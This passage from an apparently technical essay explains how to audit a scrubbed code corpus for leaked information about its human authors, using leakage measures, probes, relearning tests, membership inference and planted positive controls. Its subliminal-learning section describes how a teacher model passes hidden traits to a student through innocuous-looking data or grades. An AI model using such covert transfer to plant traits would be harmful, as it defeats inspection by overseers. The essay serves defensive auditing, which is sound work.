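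Estimating maximal leakage from examples is no easier. Issa and colleagues prove that no finite number of examples is enough unless we know a lower bound on the probability of the rarest input. Even then, the number of examples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. They conclude that designers should prefer systems simple enough to analyse mathematically over complicated ones that merely seem secure.

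### The data-processing inequality

By the *data-processing inequality*, *I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)*, a canonicalizer that works only from a program *X* can't add information about the author *Y* to its output *Z*, whether or not it uses a language model. Nor can it increase maximal leakage or the accuracy of the best possible classifier, because an adversary who has the original can always run the canonicalizer on it. Similarly, a model trained on the scrubbed corpus can't learn more about the authors from it than the corpus contains, so a true upper bound on the corpus would apply to every future model, however capable.

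But *X* has to include everything the tool reads. When the compiler copied usernames from file names into the executables Ali and colleagues studied, it added information that the source text might not have contained. The same would happen if a formatter followed each author's personal settings.

Even when the inequality holds, canonicalization can make the remaining information easier to use. Suppose one programmer tends to use many variables and another uses few. A classifier that only checks which words occur can't count the distinct variables in the original programs, because their names vary. If the canonicalizer renames the variables `v1`, `v2`, `v3` and so on, the presence of `v12` shows that the program has at least twelve. The same classifier can now use this habit to help distinguish the programmers, even though the canonicalizer has added no information.

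### Usable information

Xu and colleagues' *V-information*, or usable information, takes the learner's limits into account. *V* is a family of models, such as all random forests of a certain size. Each model *f* assigns probabilities to the possible authors, either after seeing the program or without seeing it, written *f*[∅]. Usable information is the difference between the lowest average log loss that the family can achieve without the program and with it:

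*I<sub>V</sub>(Z → Y) = min<sub>f∈V</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> f[∅](Y)] − min<sub>f∈V</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> f[Z](Y)]*

If *V* contains every possible model, this measure equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the data can increase the measure. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the decrypted text but is far harder for a language model to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks, whose internal representations can contain a lot of information in a form too complicated for a given model to extract.

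The measure is easy to calculate for a trained classifier. With *n* equally likely authors, one averages log<sub>2</sub>(*n* × the classifier's confidence in the true author) over the test programs. Apart from sampling error, this average is a lower bound on both usable and mutual information. It can be much tighter than Fano's bound because it uses the confidence in every answer, not just the number of correct answers. Horlboge and colleagues had these confidences but reported only accuracies and uncertainty scores.

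The same calculation works for a single program. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the result *pointwise* information and notes that it can be negative. With 30 authors, a confidence of 50% in the true author gives 3.9 bits, while a confidence of 1% gives −1.7 bits, because the program lowered the classifier's confidence in the true author. An auditor could use these values to find the files that leak most. A conditional version measures what the code reveals beyond another variable. Conditioning on the programming task separates style from subject matter.

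Unlike the other measures, usable information comes with a guaranteed margin of error when one estimates it from examples, but only for a chosen family of models. If no log-probability is larger in size than *B*, then with probability 1 − 2δ the error is at most

*4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)*

*N* is the number of examples, and *R* measures how easily the family fits random noise. Suppose δ is 0.05 and *B* is 5, so that no model may give an author a probability below 0.7%. With 240 files, the second term alone is about 2.3 bits, nearly half of the maximum of 4.91. With 24,000 files, it is 0.23 bits. For a large neural network, *R* would usually make the margin too wide to be useful. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best model in the family for the examples, which is uncertain for neural networks. It is therefore a practical upper bound only for small models, which excludes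 the AI system that will eventually learn from the corpus.

### Estimating the best classifier's error

Knowing the error rate of the best possible classifier, called the *Bayes error*, would give upper bounds on most of these measures. The simplest way to estimate it is to count how often each author produces each scrubbed form. This works if forms repeat, as they might for very short programs after heavy canonicalization. In ordinary code, nearly every program is unique, so counting would predict a new program's author no better than guessing.

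Cherubin and colleagues use *nearest-neighbour* classifiers instead. These name the author of the most similar known example or take a vote among several. Under mild conditions, and if the number of voters grows slowly with the number of examples, their error approaches the Bayes error as the data increase. In one simulation with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, a nearest-neighbour classifier needed 333 examples to come within the researchers' 5% tolerance, while counting needed 35,016. But when the researchers arranged the outputs so that neighbours always belonged to different secrets, the nearest-neighbour method needed more examples than counting. Code may have the same problem, since the program most similar to a solution is often another person's solution to the same task.

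An old result by Cover and Hart turns the nearest-neighbour error *R<sub>NN</sub>* into a lower bound on the Bayes error *R*\*:

*R\* ≥ ((n − 1)/n) (1 − √(1 − n R<sub>NN</sub>/(n − 1)))*

This gives an upper bound on leakage, but only as the training data grows without limit. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier had reached 7.1% accuracy among 30 authors. The best possible classifier could then be right at most 22% of the time, and min-entropy leakage would be between 1.09 and 2.75 bits. Near chance, small errors in the measured accuracy change the bound a lot. If the nearest-neighbour classifier were one percentage point above chance, the best classifier could be right up to 13% of the time.

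Nobody can say in general how much training data is enough. For any learning method, there are distributions for which the error approaches the best possible value, the Bayes error, arbitrarily slowly (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995; Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996, chapter "Slow Rates of Convergence"). An upper bound on leakage estimated from test data therefore always depends on an assumption about the code, such as that similar programs tend to have the same author.

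Cherubin and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no confidence intervals, and this weakens one of their results. They tested whether response times revealed if two readings came from the same electronic passport. For two countries' passports, an older tool found no evidence of leakage, while theirs guessed correctly 51% and 54% of the time. They interpret this as proof that an attack exists, but they had only about 1,000 examples, and 51% accuracy on that many could easily be chance.

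Another approach estimates the Bayes error without training a classifier. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) does this for two-class problems, such as predicting which of two countries an author comes from. If η is the true probability of one class given the program, the best classifier errs with probability min(η, 1 − η), and averaging this over many programs gives the Bayes error. For four programs with η equal to 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.3, so the best possible accuracy is 70%.

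η is hard to find. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses a collection of images that were each labelled by about 50 people, so that the share of votes approximates η. But the labellers saw only shrunken versions of the images, and the resulting estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the actual error of an existing neural network. People who guess an author's country from scrubbed code would probably do worse, and their confusion would make the code look safer than it is.

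Using a classifier's confidence as η has a similar problem, even if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A classifier that gives every program a 50% chance of coming from either country is perfectly calibrated when the countries are equally common. An auditor using it would conclude that no classifier can beat 50% accuracy, even if every program contained its country's name. Ushio and colleagues prove that a particular kind of calibration gives the right answer with enough data, provided the original confidences rank the programs correctly by η, which they would not if the adversary missed the relevant clue.

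### Leakage per file and across a corpus

An AI system learns from the whole corpus, so a leak that is negligible in one file can still matter. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) used version-control records to divide C++ files from GitHub into fragments that each had one author. In the subset they describe in detail, more than half of the fragments were one line long. Among 106 programmers, a random forest identified the author of a single fragment about 73% of the time. When they averaged its confidences over fragments known to have the same author, accuracy was above 95% with two fragments and 99% with 15. A classifier that was right on 38% of single fragments reached over 90% accuracy with ten.

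Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing projects, since Dauber and colleagues don't describe limiting each project's fragments to either the training data or the test data. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) cautions that fragment-level accuracy falls sharply when a fragment shows little sign of style. But pooling helps even a poor classifier, as long as its errors differ from fragment to fragment.

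Maximal leakage gives a limit on what pooling can achieve. If an author's files are independent of one another once the author is known, then

*L(Y → Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>m</sub>) ≤ L(Y → Z<sub>1</sub>) + … + L(Y → Z<sub>m</sub>)*

Mutual information can also add up across files. At 0.1 bits per file, 50 files could be enough to identify one of 30 authors. To guarantee that 1,000 files together leak no more than 1 bit, the average file could leak only 0.001 bits. For 30 equally likely authors, the best possible accuracy on one file would then be 3.336%, compared with 3.333% for random guessing. Detecting such a small difference would take hundreds of millions of test files, so testing single files can't provide this guarantee.

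Min-entropy leakage doesn't add up in this way when some authors are more prolific than others. Suppose a senior developer wrote 90% of the folders in a corpus and a junior one wrote the rest. A certain habit appears in 20% of the senior's files and 80% of the junior's. The best guess for a single file is the senior developer whether or not the file shows the habit, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. With ten files from the same folder, the best guess is right 99% of the time. Maximal leakage doesn't depend on how prolific the authors are. It is 0.68 bits for a single file, so the auditor would have seen the risk by using it.

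Files from one project are often not independent, and then even the sum can be too low. For example, tools that shorten the names in JavaScript can also produce a source map, a file that links each short name to the original. The shortened code and the map may each reveal little about the author, but together they restore the names the author chose, in context.

Pooling also affects what a corpus reveals about people in general. The classifier in the earlier example reliably recognizes a whole corpus of human code, even though it is only 51% accurate on single programs and each answer carries about 0.0003 bits of mutual information.

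### Requirements for a design without human models

A measure for this design must cover traits that nobody has labelled, because no list of facts about people is complete. It should reflect what the eventual learner can extract, since a clue that no feasible system can find does no harm. It should also capture the total leakage across a corpus, even when each file leaks little. The table compares the candidate measures on these requirements and on whether one can put an upper bound on each.

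| Measure | Unlabelled traits | Learner's capacity | Whole corpus | Upper bound in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, top-*n* accuracy | no | only the classifier tested | only by testing pooled files | no |
| Uncertainty score | no | only the classifier tested | no | no |
| Mutual information | only traits that follow from the label | no | adds up for independent files | if there are few possible outputs |
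| Min-entropy leakage | reliably only if authors are equally likely | no | adds up only if authors are also equally likely | if there are few possible outputs |
| g-leakage | only what the gain function covers | no | only under further conditions | if there are few possible outputs |
| Maximal leakage | any trait that follows from the input | no | adds up for independent files | if there are few possible outputs |
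| Usable information | no | yes | no general rule | for small families of models |

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) derives bounds on the g-leakage of combined systems. An auditor could apply these bounds to several files, but they require assumptions about how the parts interact.

Maximal leakage comes closest to covering unlabelled traits, but like all the information measures, it only measures how much an output reveals about something that varies. "People fall ill" is true in every corpus of human code, so there is no uncertainty about it for a program to reduce. In the payroll corpus, the maximal leakage about the author is zero because all the authors' folders are identical. To measure what such code reveals about people, the input would have to be a description of the human population, with alternatives in which people never fall ill or don't need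 weekends. The developer would then need to know what code those people would have written. Comparing human code with a contrast corpus is a crude substitute that considers only two possibilities.

Maximal leakage also ignores the learner's capacity, so it would count a well-encrypted name as a complete leak. Usable information avoids this, but it requires the auditor to choose a label to predict and a family of models, *V*. If *V* is weaker than the future system, the result will be too low. The right *V* would include whatever that system can learn to compute, and the most direct way to find this out is to train a similar system on the corpus and examine it.

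## Probing models trained on the corpus

Finding out what a large model has learned from a corpus requires examining the model, because it may learn things that no test of single files can detect. It trains on millions of programs, so it can pick up regularities too faint or too rare to help a classifier trained on a few thousand. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 acquired some basic French from English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. A model may also ignore clues that a classifier finds if they don't help with the model's own task.

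### A human model learned from chess moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The models received only the moves, not the rules or the players' ratings. Weak and strong players choose different moves, so estimating a player's strength helps with prediction, and both models learned to do it. That estimate is a simple model of a human, learned from data that contain no descriptions of people. A model trained to continue programs could benefit in the same way from estimating the programmer's skill.

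Karvonen detected the estimate with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen property from another model's internal activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained model, so that nothing in the experiment changes it.
2. Run new games through it and record the activations at one layer. In Karvonen's models, these are 512 numbers for each character.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the property from these numbers.
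4. Test the classifier on games that it wasn't trained on.

Karvonen's probes were linear classifiers:

*P = softmax(A W)*

Here *A* is the list of activations, *W* contains the weights the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For the larger model, the best probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy.

To apply this to code, an auditor would collect programs from outside the corpus, run them through the same canonicalizer, and label them with their authors' skill, country or another attribute. The test programs should come from new authors and solve new tasks, for the same reasons as with group predictors. The auditor should also choose the layer on a separate set of programs, because picking the best of many layers on the test set inflates the result. A probe can't identify authors who are missing from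 its training data, but it can be trained to predict whether two programs have the same author, and the auditor can test that on pairs of programs by new people.

### Controls for a successful probe

High accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned the attribute in training, because the probe may have done the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun. In their *control task*, every distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

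*selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels*

Linear probes tended to be more selective than larger ones at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting models, cautions that when selectivity is low, the model may still represent the property, but the experiment can't show that it does.

Random labels are useful only if they are assigned according to something the probe might use. Assigning them by author, as in the coin toss for group predictors, only checks that the auditor has separated the authors properly. A probe for skill might instead detect the programming task, since stronger programmers attempt harder problems.

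*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls for a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model answer directly. States from early steps helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they were detecting more than position. An auditor could likewise shuffle the skill labels among solutions to the same problem.

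Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses prompts instead of a separate classifier to probe a model. This method reached 74% accuracy on random labels, only about 20 points less than on the real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. The paper argues that the control assumes success on random labels comes from the probe alone, which need not be true.

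The auditor also probes an *untrained network*, which has the same design but random weights. Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe can still find clues that were already in the data. Karvonen's probes reached about 70% on untrained networks, so training accounts for roughly 20 of the 90 percentage points. For code, a model trained on a contrast corpus would be a better comparison, because training on any code may produce features, such as how deeply loops nest, that make skill easier to detect even if the model was never trained on human work.

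Simple classifiers that use only the text are another baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for the authorship of texts with classifiers that use short sequences of characters or words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the model's input before any processing. If a classifier that counts short character sequences does as well as the probe, we learn little about the model from the probe. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming problem, but the probe still worked after a correction for length. A probe for programming skill needs the same correction, since the stronger Code Jam contestants wrote longer programs.

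### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy although one needed far more examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as well as the result. Suppose someone has the activations for 1,000 programs, and we want to send that person the authors' groups in as few bits as possible. Without the activations, two equally common groups cost one bit per program, or 1,000 bits in total. With them, both sides can train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* then costs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a good prediction saves most of a bit. The total is

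*L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p(y<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t−1</sub>)*

where *θ<sub>t−1</sub>* is the probe after training on the first *t* − 1 labels.

Suppose a probe guesses at random for the first 100 labels and is 95% accurate afterwards, with confidence that matches its accuracy. The total is about 358 bits. If it needed 600 labels to reach the same accuracy, the total would be about 715 bits. In the first case, the model represents the groups in a form that is easy to learn. The auditor can compare these totals with those for random labels and for an untrained network. Like usable information, though, the result depends on the family of probes. If no probe in the family can find a trait, the total for that trait is the full 1,000 bits.

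An auditor must also decide how powerful the probe should be. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), which probes coding models to predict whether their output will work and be secure, uses both linear probes and small neural networks. An auditor worried about missing a leak should also use both. But the more computation the probe does, the weaker the evidence that the model already represented the concept.

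### Existing probes of code models

Nobody appears to have published a probe of a model trained only on canonicalized code. The nearest work concerns models trained on ordinary text and code. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 embedding models, which turn a program into a list of numbers that software can compare with others. They froze each model and trained a small neural network to identify from these numbers who wrote a Code Jam solution, with 50 authors in each of three programming languages. The score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over authors, ranged from 0.42 to 0.99, where random guessing would give about 0.02.

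Sun and colleagues kept only one solution per author and task, so the probe couldn't match an author's duplicates. But they don't describe deleting comments, so the highest scores may be partly due to the author tags in many Code Jam files.

They also tested the embeddings without a trained probe, by checking whether a program's ten nearest neighbours included another by the same author. They did 97% of the time with the best model on this test but only 32% of the time with Qwen3-8B, where chance is about 18%. Qwen3-8B was much better at finding programs that solve the same problem in another language. Across the 14 models, the two abilities had a correlation of −0.93. Qwen3-8B's training had made the author's style less prominent but had not removed it, since the trained probe still scored between 0.43 and 0.55 with this model, more than 20 times the chance rate.

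Sun and colleagues then rewrote programs without changing their behavior. Changing the form of loops and branches moved the embeddings least, while adding useless code or dividing the program into functions differently moved them most. How a programmer divides code into functions also survives renaming, so it would be a sensible early target for a probe of a model trained on scrubbed syntax trees.

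Nobody seems to have probed a code model for the skill of the programmers whose code it processes. According to *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), earlier probes of code models looked for syntax, information about names, and program equivalence. Newer probes predict whether the model's own code will be correct. A probe for human skill would need only programs by people with known skill ratings, such as Codeforces submissions.

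More evidence about shared bugs comes from the code that models write. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, gave OpenAI's Codex and similar models the code leading up to a known one-line mistake. The models produced the programmer's mistake up to twice as often as the known correction. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that code models still write many bugs more often than their fixes, especially when the training data contained only the buggy version. Yet the same models gave the fixed code a higher score on some measures of probability, so an auditor who compared only those probabilities would miss this tendency.

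A model that repeats a bug word for word may only have memorized it. A better test would use mistakes that programmers made after the corpus was collected. If the model predicts those better than artificial bugs of similar complexity, it has learned something about what people overlook.

### Information the model uses

A probe can find information that has no influence on what the model does. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes identified with up to 72% accuracy whether the name at the end of a message was typical of women or men, but changing the name had no effect on the model's answers. Writing styles associated with women or men were easier to decode, and they did change the answers.

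The difference matters because a human model is, by definition, a representation that a system *uses* to predict or explain people. To test for use, one changes the representation and observes the output. The simplest intervention adds a direction *d* to the activations *x*:

*x′ = x + αd*

The number *α* sets the size of the change. To get a direction for skill, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The models then played against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the skill direction raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. The increase is better evidence than the decrease, because a badly chosen intervention could also make a model play worse. Karvonen suggests that the model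 had treated the random moves as the work of weak players and continued the game in the same way.

Another intervention removes a direction. If *d* has length 1, then

*x′ = x − (x · d) d*

leaves nothing for a probe that looks only along *d*. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find such directions, removed them, and measured how much worse the model performed. For a code model, one could remove the direction for skill and check whether the model predicts beginners' and experts' programs less accurately. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage to expect from any such change.

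*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. It breaks the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B into many simpler features to study a probe that detects whether statements are true. The features the probe relied on overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features used only by the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

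A model may also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the objects' activations strongly influenced the final count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count easily, but the activations no longer influenced the answer. An auditor who probes one layer and intervenes only there could therefore miss a human model.

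Unused information is not necessarily harmless either. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model built to predict the moves of players at a given rating, including their mistakes. In positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones, probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate whichever rating the model was given. So the model still represented the threat when it predicted that a weak player would miss it.

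When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, the share of positions in which the model chose the best move at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Amplifying features related to the relevant concept raised it to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The model already contained the information it needed to choose better moves, and a small change was enough to make it use that information. A developer therefore can't conclude from a coding system's output that the system contains no information about people, because further training might bring that information out.

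### Relearning tests

A *relearning test* measures how quickly a model learns a certain kind of knowledge during further training. Fast learning suggests that the model already had much of what it needed. Unlike a probe, the test doesn't require a label for each hidden trait, only data that involve people.

*Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered pretraining, provides a precedent. It describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged documents about potentially dangerous biology, and the strongest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as many as models that had learned the material and then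 been trained to suppress it. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression, but it had no effect on the filtered models, which could gain the missing knowledge only from data that contained it.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases in them. At the largest size, the model trained without those words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents deleted, the fraction was about 1/30.

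They then trained each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. A model that had learned medicine and then undergone *unlearning*, a procedure meant to remove the knowledge, needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up than the model that had never received the medical words. For each model, they used the learning rate at which it caught up fastest, because a poorly chosen rate could make a model seem ignorant. *DETER* (2026) adopts the same measure.

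Rathi and Radford found that probes could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, although the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They think the filtered models distinguished familiar words from unfamiliar ones. When the probes had to tell neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar, they did worse on the filtered models. A probe that detects whether a program concerns people could therefore succeed on a model with no knowledge of people. An auditor should test finer distinctions, such as which of two messages people would find more persuasive.

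The test needs at least two models with the same design and amount of training, one trained on the canonicalized human code and the other on a contrast corpus. The auditor then trains both on a small set of human-related data and records how many examples each needs to reach the same accuracy on new data. The set has to be small because, with enough examples, both models would learn the material from scratch.

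The model trained on human code may learn everything faster, since human programs are more varied and useful than random ones. A second set of data, similar in form but not produced by people, can correct for this. For example, chess games between people could be the human-related data, and games between chess programs the control. Suppose the contrast model needs 40,000 human games and the model trained on human code needs 10,000, a fourfold advantage. If they need 42,000 and 12,000 computer games, the general advantage is a factor of 3.5, and only the remaining factor of about 1.14 might reflect knowledge of people.

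Chess would cover only a small part of what matters, so the auditor should repeat the test with other records of human choices. Ordinary English text is less suitable because neither model would know English, and both would spend most of the additional training learning it.

Model size also affects the result. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but larger models also needed less additional training to catch up, relative to their original training. Results from a small model therefore can't be applied directly to a large one. Testing several sizes and looking for a trend is safer.

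Slow relearning is also ambiguous if the developer has tried to prevent relearning. *DETER* investigates whether material a filter would exclude can instead be used to make a model harder to train on the subject of that material. A model treated this way might learn slowly even if it has encountered the subject before.

### Inferring whose code a model learned from

*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a particular file was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) applies this to code models, including the large models CodeGen and StarCoder. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) improves the measurement by scoring only the tokens that the programmer chose, leaving out those that the grammar requires, such as the colon after a condition in Python.

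*User inference* is an attempt to determine whether any of a person's work was in the training data. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), the attacker can query the model and has a few samples by that person, which need not be in the training set. The attack succeeded almost every time on some text datasets. It worked best on people with unusual data, people whose samples share recognizable features, and people who contributed a large share of the data, so a prolific programmer with odd habits would be an easy target.

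This is a useful test of identity leakage in a trained model, because success on new samples means that the model has learned something about the person beyond particular files. An auditor could train one model with a programmer's scrubbed code and another without it, then compare their predictions on *m* later programs by the same person:

*S = (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> [ p<sub>with</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) / p<sub>without</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) ]*

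If *S* is clearly higher for this programmer than for strangers working on similar tasks, the model has learned personal habits. The later programs should come from a different project, because otherwise *S* may reflect the project's vocabulary. The test matters most for people who might one day oversee the system.

The closest published experiment to training on canonicalized code concerns membership inference. In *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight existing code models on Java programs rewritten using 23 rules from earlier work that don't change what the programs do. The models' accuracy at completing code fell by at most 1.5%, an encouraging sign that scrubbed code may still be useful. Replacing variable names with random ones reduced the success of membership inference by 10.19%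 for one model, and applying all the rules together didn't reduce it further.

Even that modest protection may be overstated. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a dishonest developer could hide the use of restricted code, so their detector checked the original programs against a model trained on the rewritten ones, as a static adversary would. An auditor who knows the scrubbing rules could apply them to the program first and would probably detect more. All eight models had also learned from ordinary code before the experiment, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn from rewritten code alone.

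### Subliminal learning

The rewriting tool may itself add human information, especially if it is a language model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. The experimenter removes any visible reference to cats and trains a "student" on about 10,000 of these outputs. After training, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Kim and Choi note in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that code can carry traits in the same way.

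In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also explained this mathematically. If two networks start with the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step that teaches the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. Networks that start from different random weights don't share a direction in this way.

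Later work has weakened this condition. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits transferred through number sequences even between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design. They trained thousands of students and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small language models, and for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models.

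| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

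The increase is the median change, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer evidently does not require shared starting weights, but it is usually weak without them. The largest increase in the fourth row, however, was 61 points.

Tang and colleagues also investigated what carried the preference. They replaced the teacher's sequences with randomly drawn numbers, preserving only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. When the teacher and student were the same model, these artificial data produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A signal like this is spread over the whole dataset, so inspecting single files for suspicious content would not reveal it.

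Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the transfer depends on a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights. Kim and Choi found that a trait can pass through scores alone. Their student trained only on its own outputs, which a judge model with a hidden trait had graded. A developer who keeps human-trained models away from the corpus but uses one to grade the system's answers could let the same kind of information back in.

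These experiments point to a risk in scrubbing code with a language model that has itself learned from people. They don't show that people pass on their traits through code in the same way. A programmer and a neural network share no starting weights, and a model can learn human habits from code through ordinary statistics. Training a new system from random weights avoids the conditions under which transfer was strongest. But the students in these experiments had already been pretrained, so the results don't establish what would happen to a system that learns only from rewritten code.

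An auditor could test this directly by giving one copy of the rewriter an artificial preference and leaving another copy unchanged. The preference should be one that code can express, such as favoring certain numbers, because models trained on the corpus would not know enough English to answer questions about animals. Both copies would rewrite the same programs. The auditor would then remove the programs in which the preference is visible, train a new model on each remaining set, and check whether the two models still differ.

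## Combining the tests in an audit

The order of the tests matters, because a username left in the metadata or an adversary too weak to notice anything can spoil every later result. Suppose a developer has compiled a large collection of C programs to optimized LLVM IR, replaced the names and deleted the debugging data. An audit of this corpus could take seven steps:

1. State the target: which leakage matters and how much of it the developer will tolerate.
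2. Remove toolchain artefacts, such as file names that contain usernames, and set aside some authors and tasks for the final test.
3. Plant known signals in a copy of the original programs and scrub that copy too.
4. Train adaptive adversaries to recognize both the planted signals and the real authors.
5. Test for group and aggregate leakage, then train a model on the corpus and probe it, with controls.
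6. Repair the scrubber wherever a test found a leak, and check that the code is still useful.
7. Retest with adversaries, authors and tasks that played no part in the repair.

Setting data aside is easy to get wrong. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, a study of the precision of language-model benchmarks, Qiu (2026) at first split a set of maths problems separately at each difficulty level. Because the same question came in easier and harder versions, nearly all the original questions in one part also appeared in the other. Code has the same problem when one repository is a copy of another, so the auditor should look for near-duplicates before dividing the authors.

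### The average author and the most exposed one

A testable target might be that no adversary within the auditor's budget can pick the right author from 30 equally likely candidates more than 4.3% of the time, where chance is 3.3%. Nobody can test a target such as "no human information".

The target should also specify whether the limit applies to the average author or to the most exposed one. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the difference with a deliberately bad privacy defence that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data, but nothing about anyone else. Most evaluations average an attack's success over the whole dataset, so with 50,000 records this defence would look almost perfect.

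A scrubber could fail in the same way. If it left a signature in one programmer's files and erased every trace of 999 others, the best possible accuracy would be 0.2%, compared with 0.1% by chance. That would matter a great deal if this programmer later oversaw the AI system. The auditor should report the accuracy for each author as well as the average.

### Planted signals

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs the test on a sample known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory can't trust its other negative results. The known sample is a *positive control*, and an audit needs one for the same reason.

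To make one for code, the auditor copies the original programs, picks half the authors at random and adds a new habit to their programs. For example, a tool could rewrite every sum of two variables so that the variable declared later comes first. The auditor then scrubs the whole copy and trains an adversary to tell which authors received the habit, testing it on authors who weren't in its training data. Because the choice was random, the two groups should not differ systematically in any other way.

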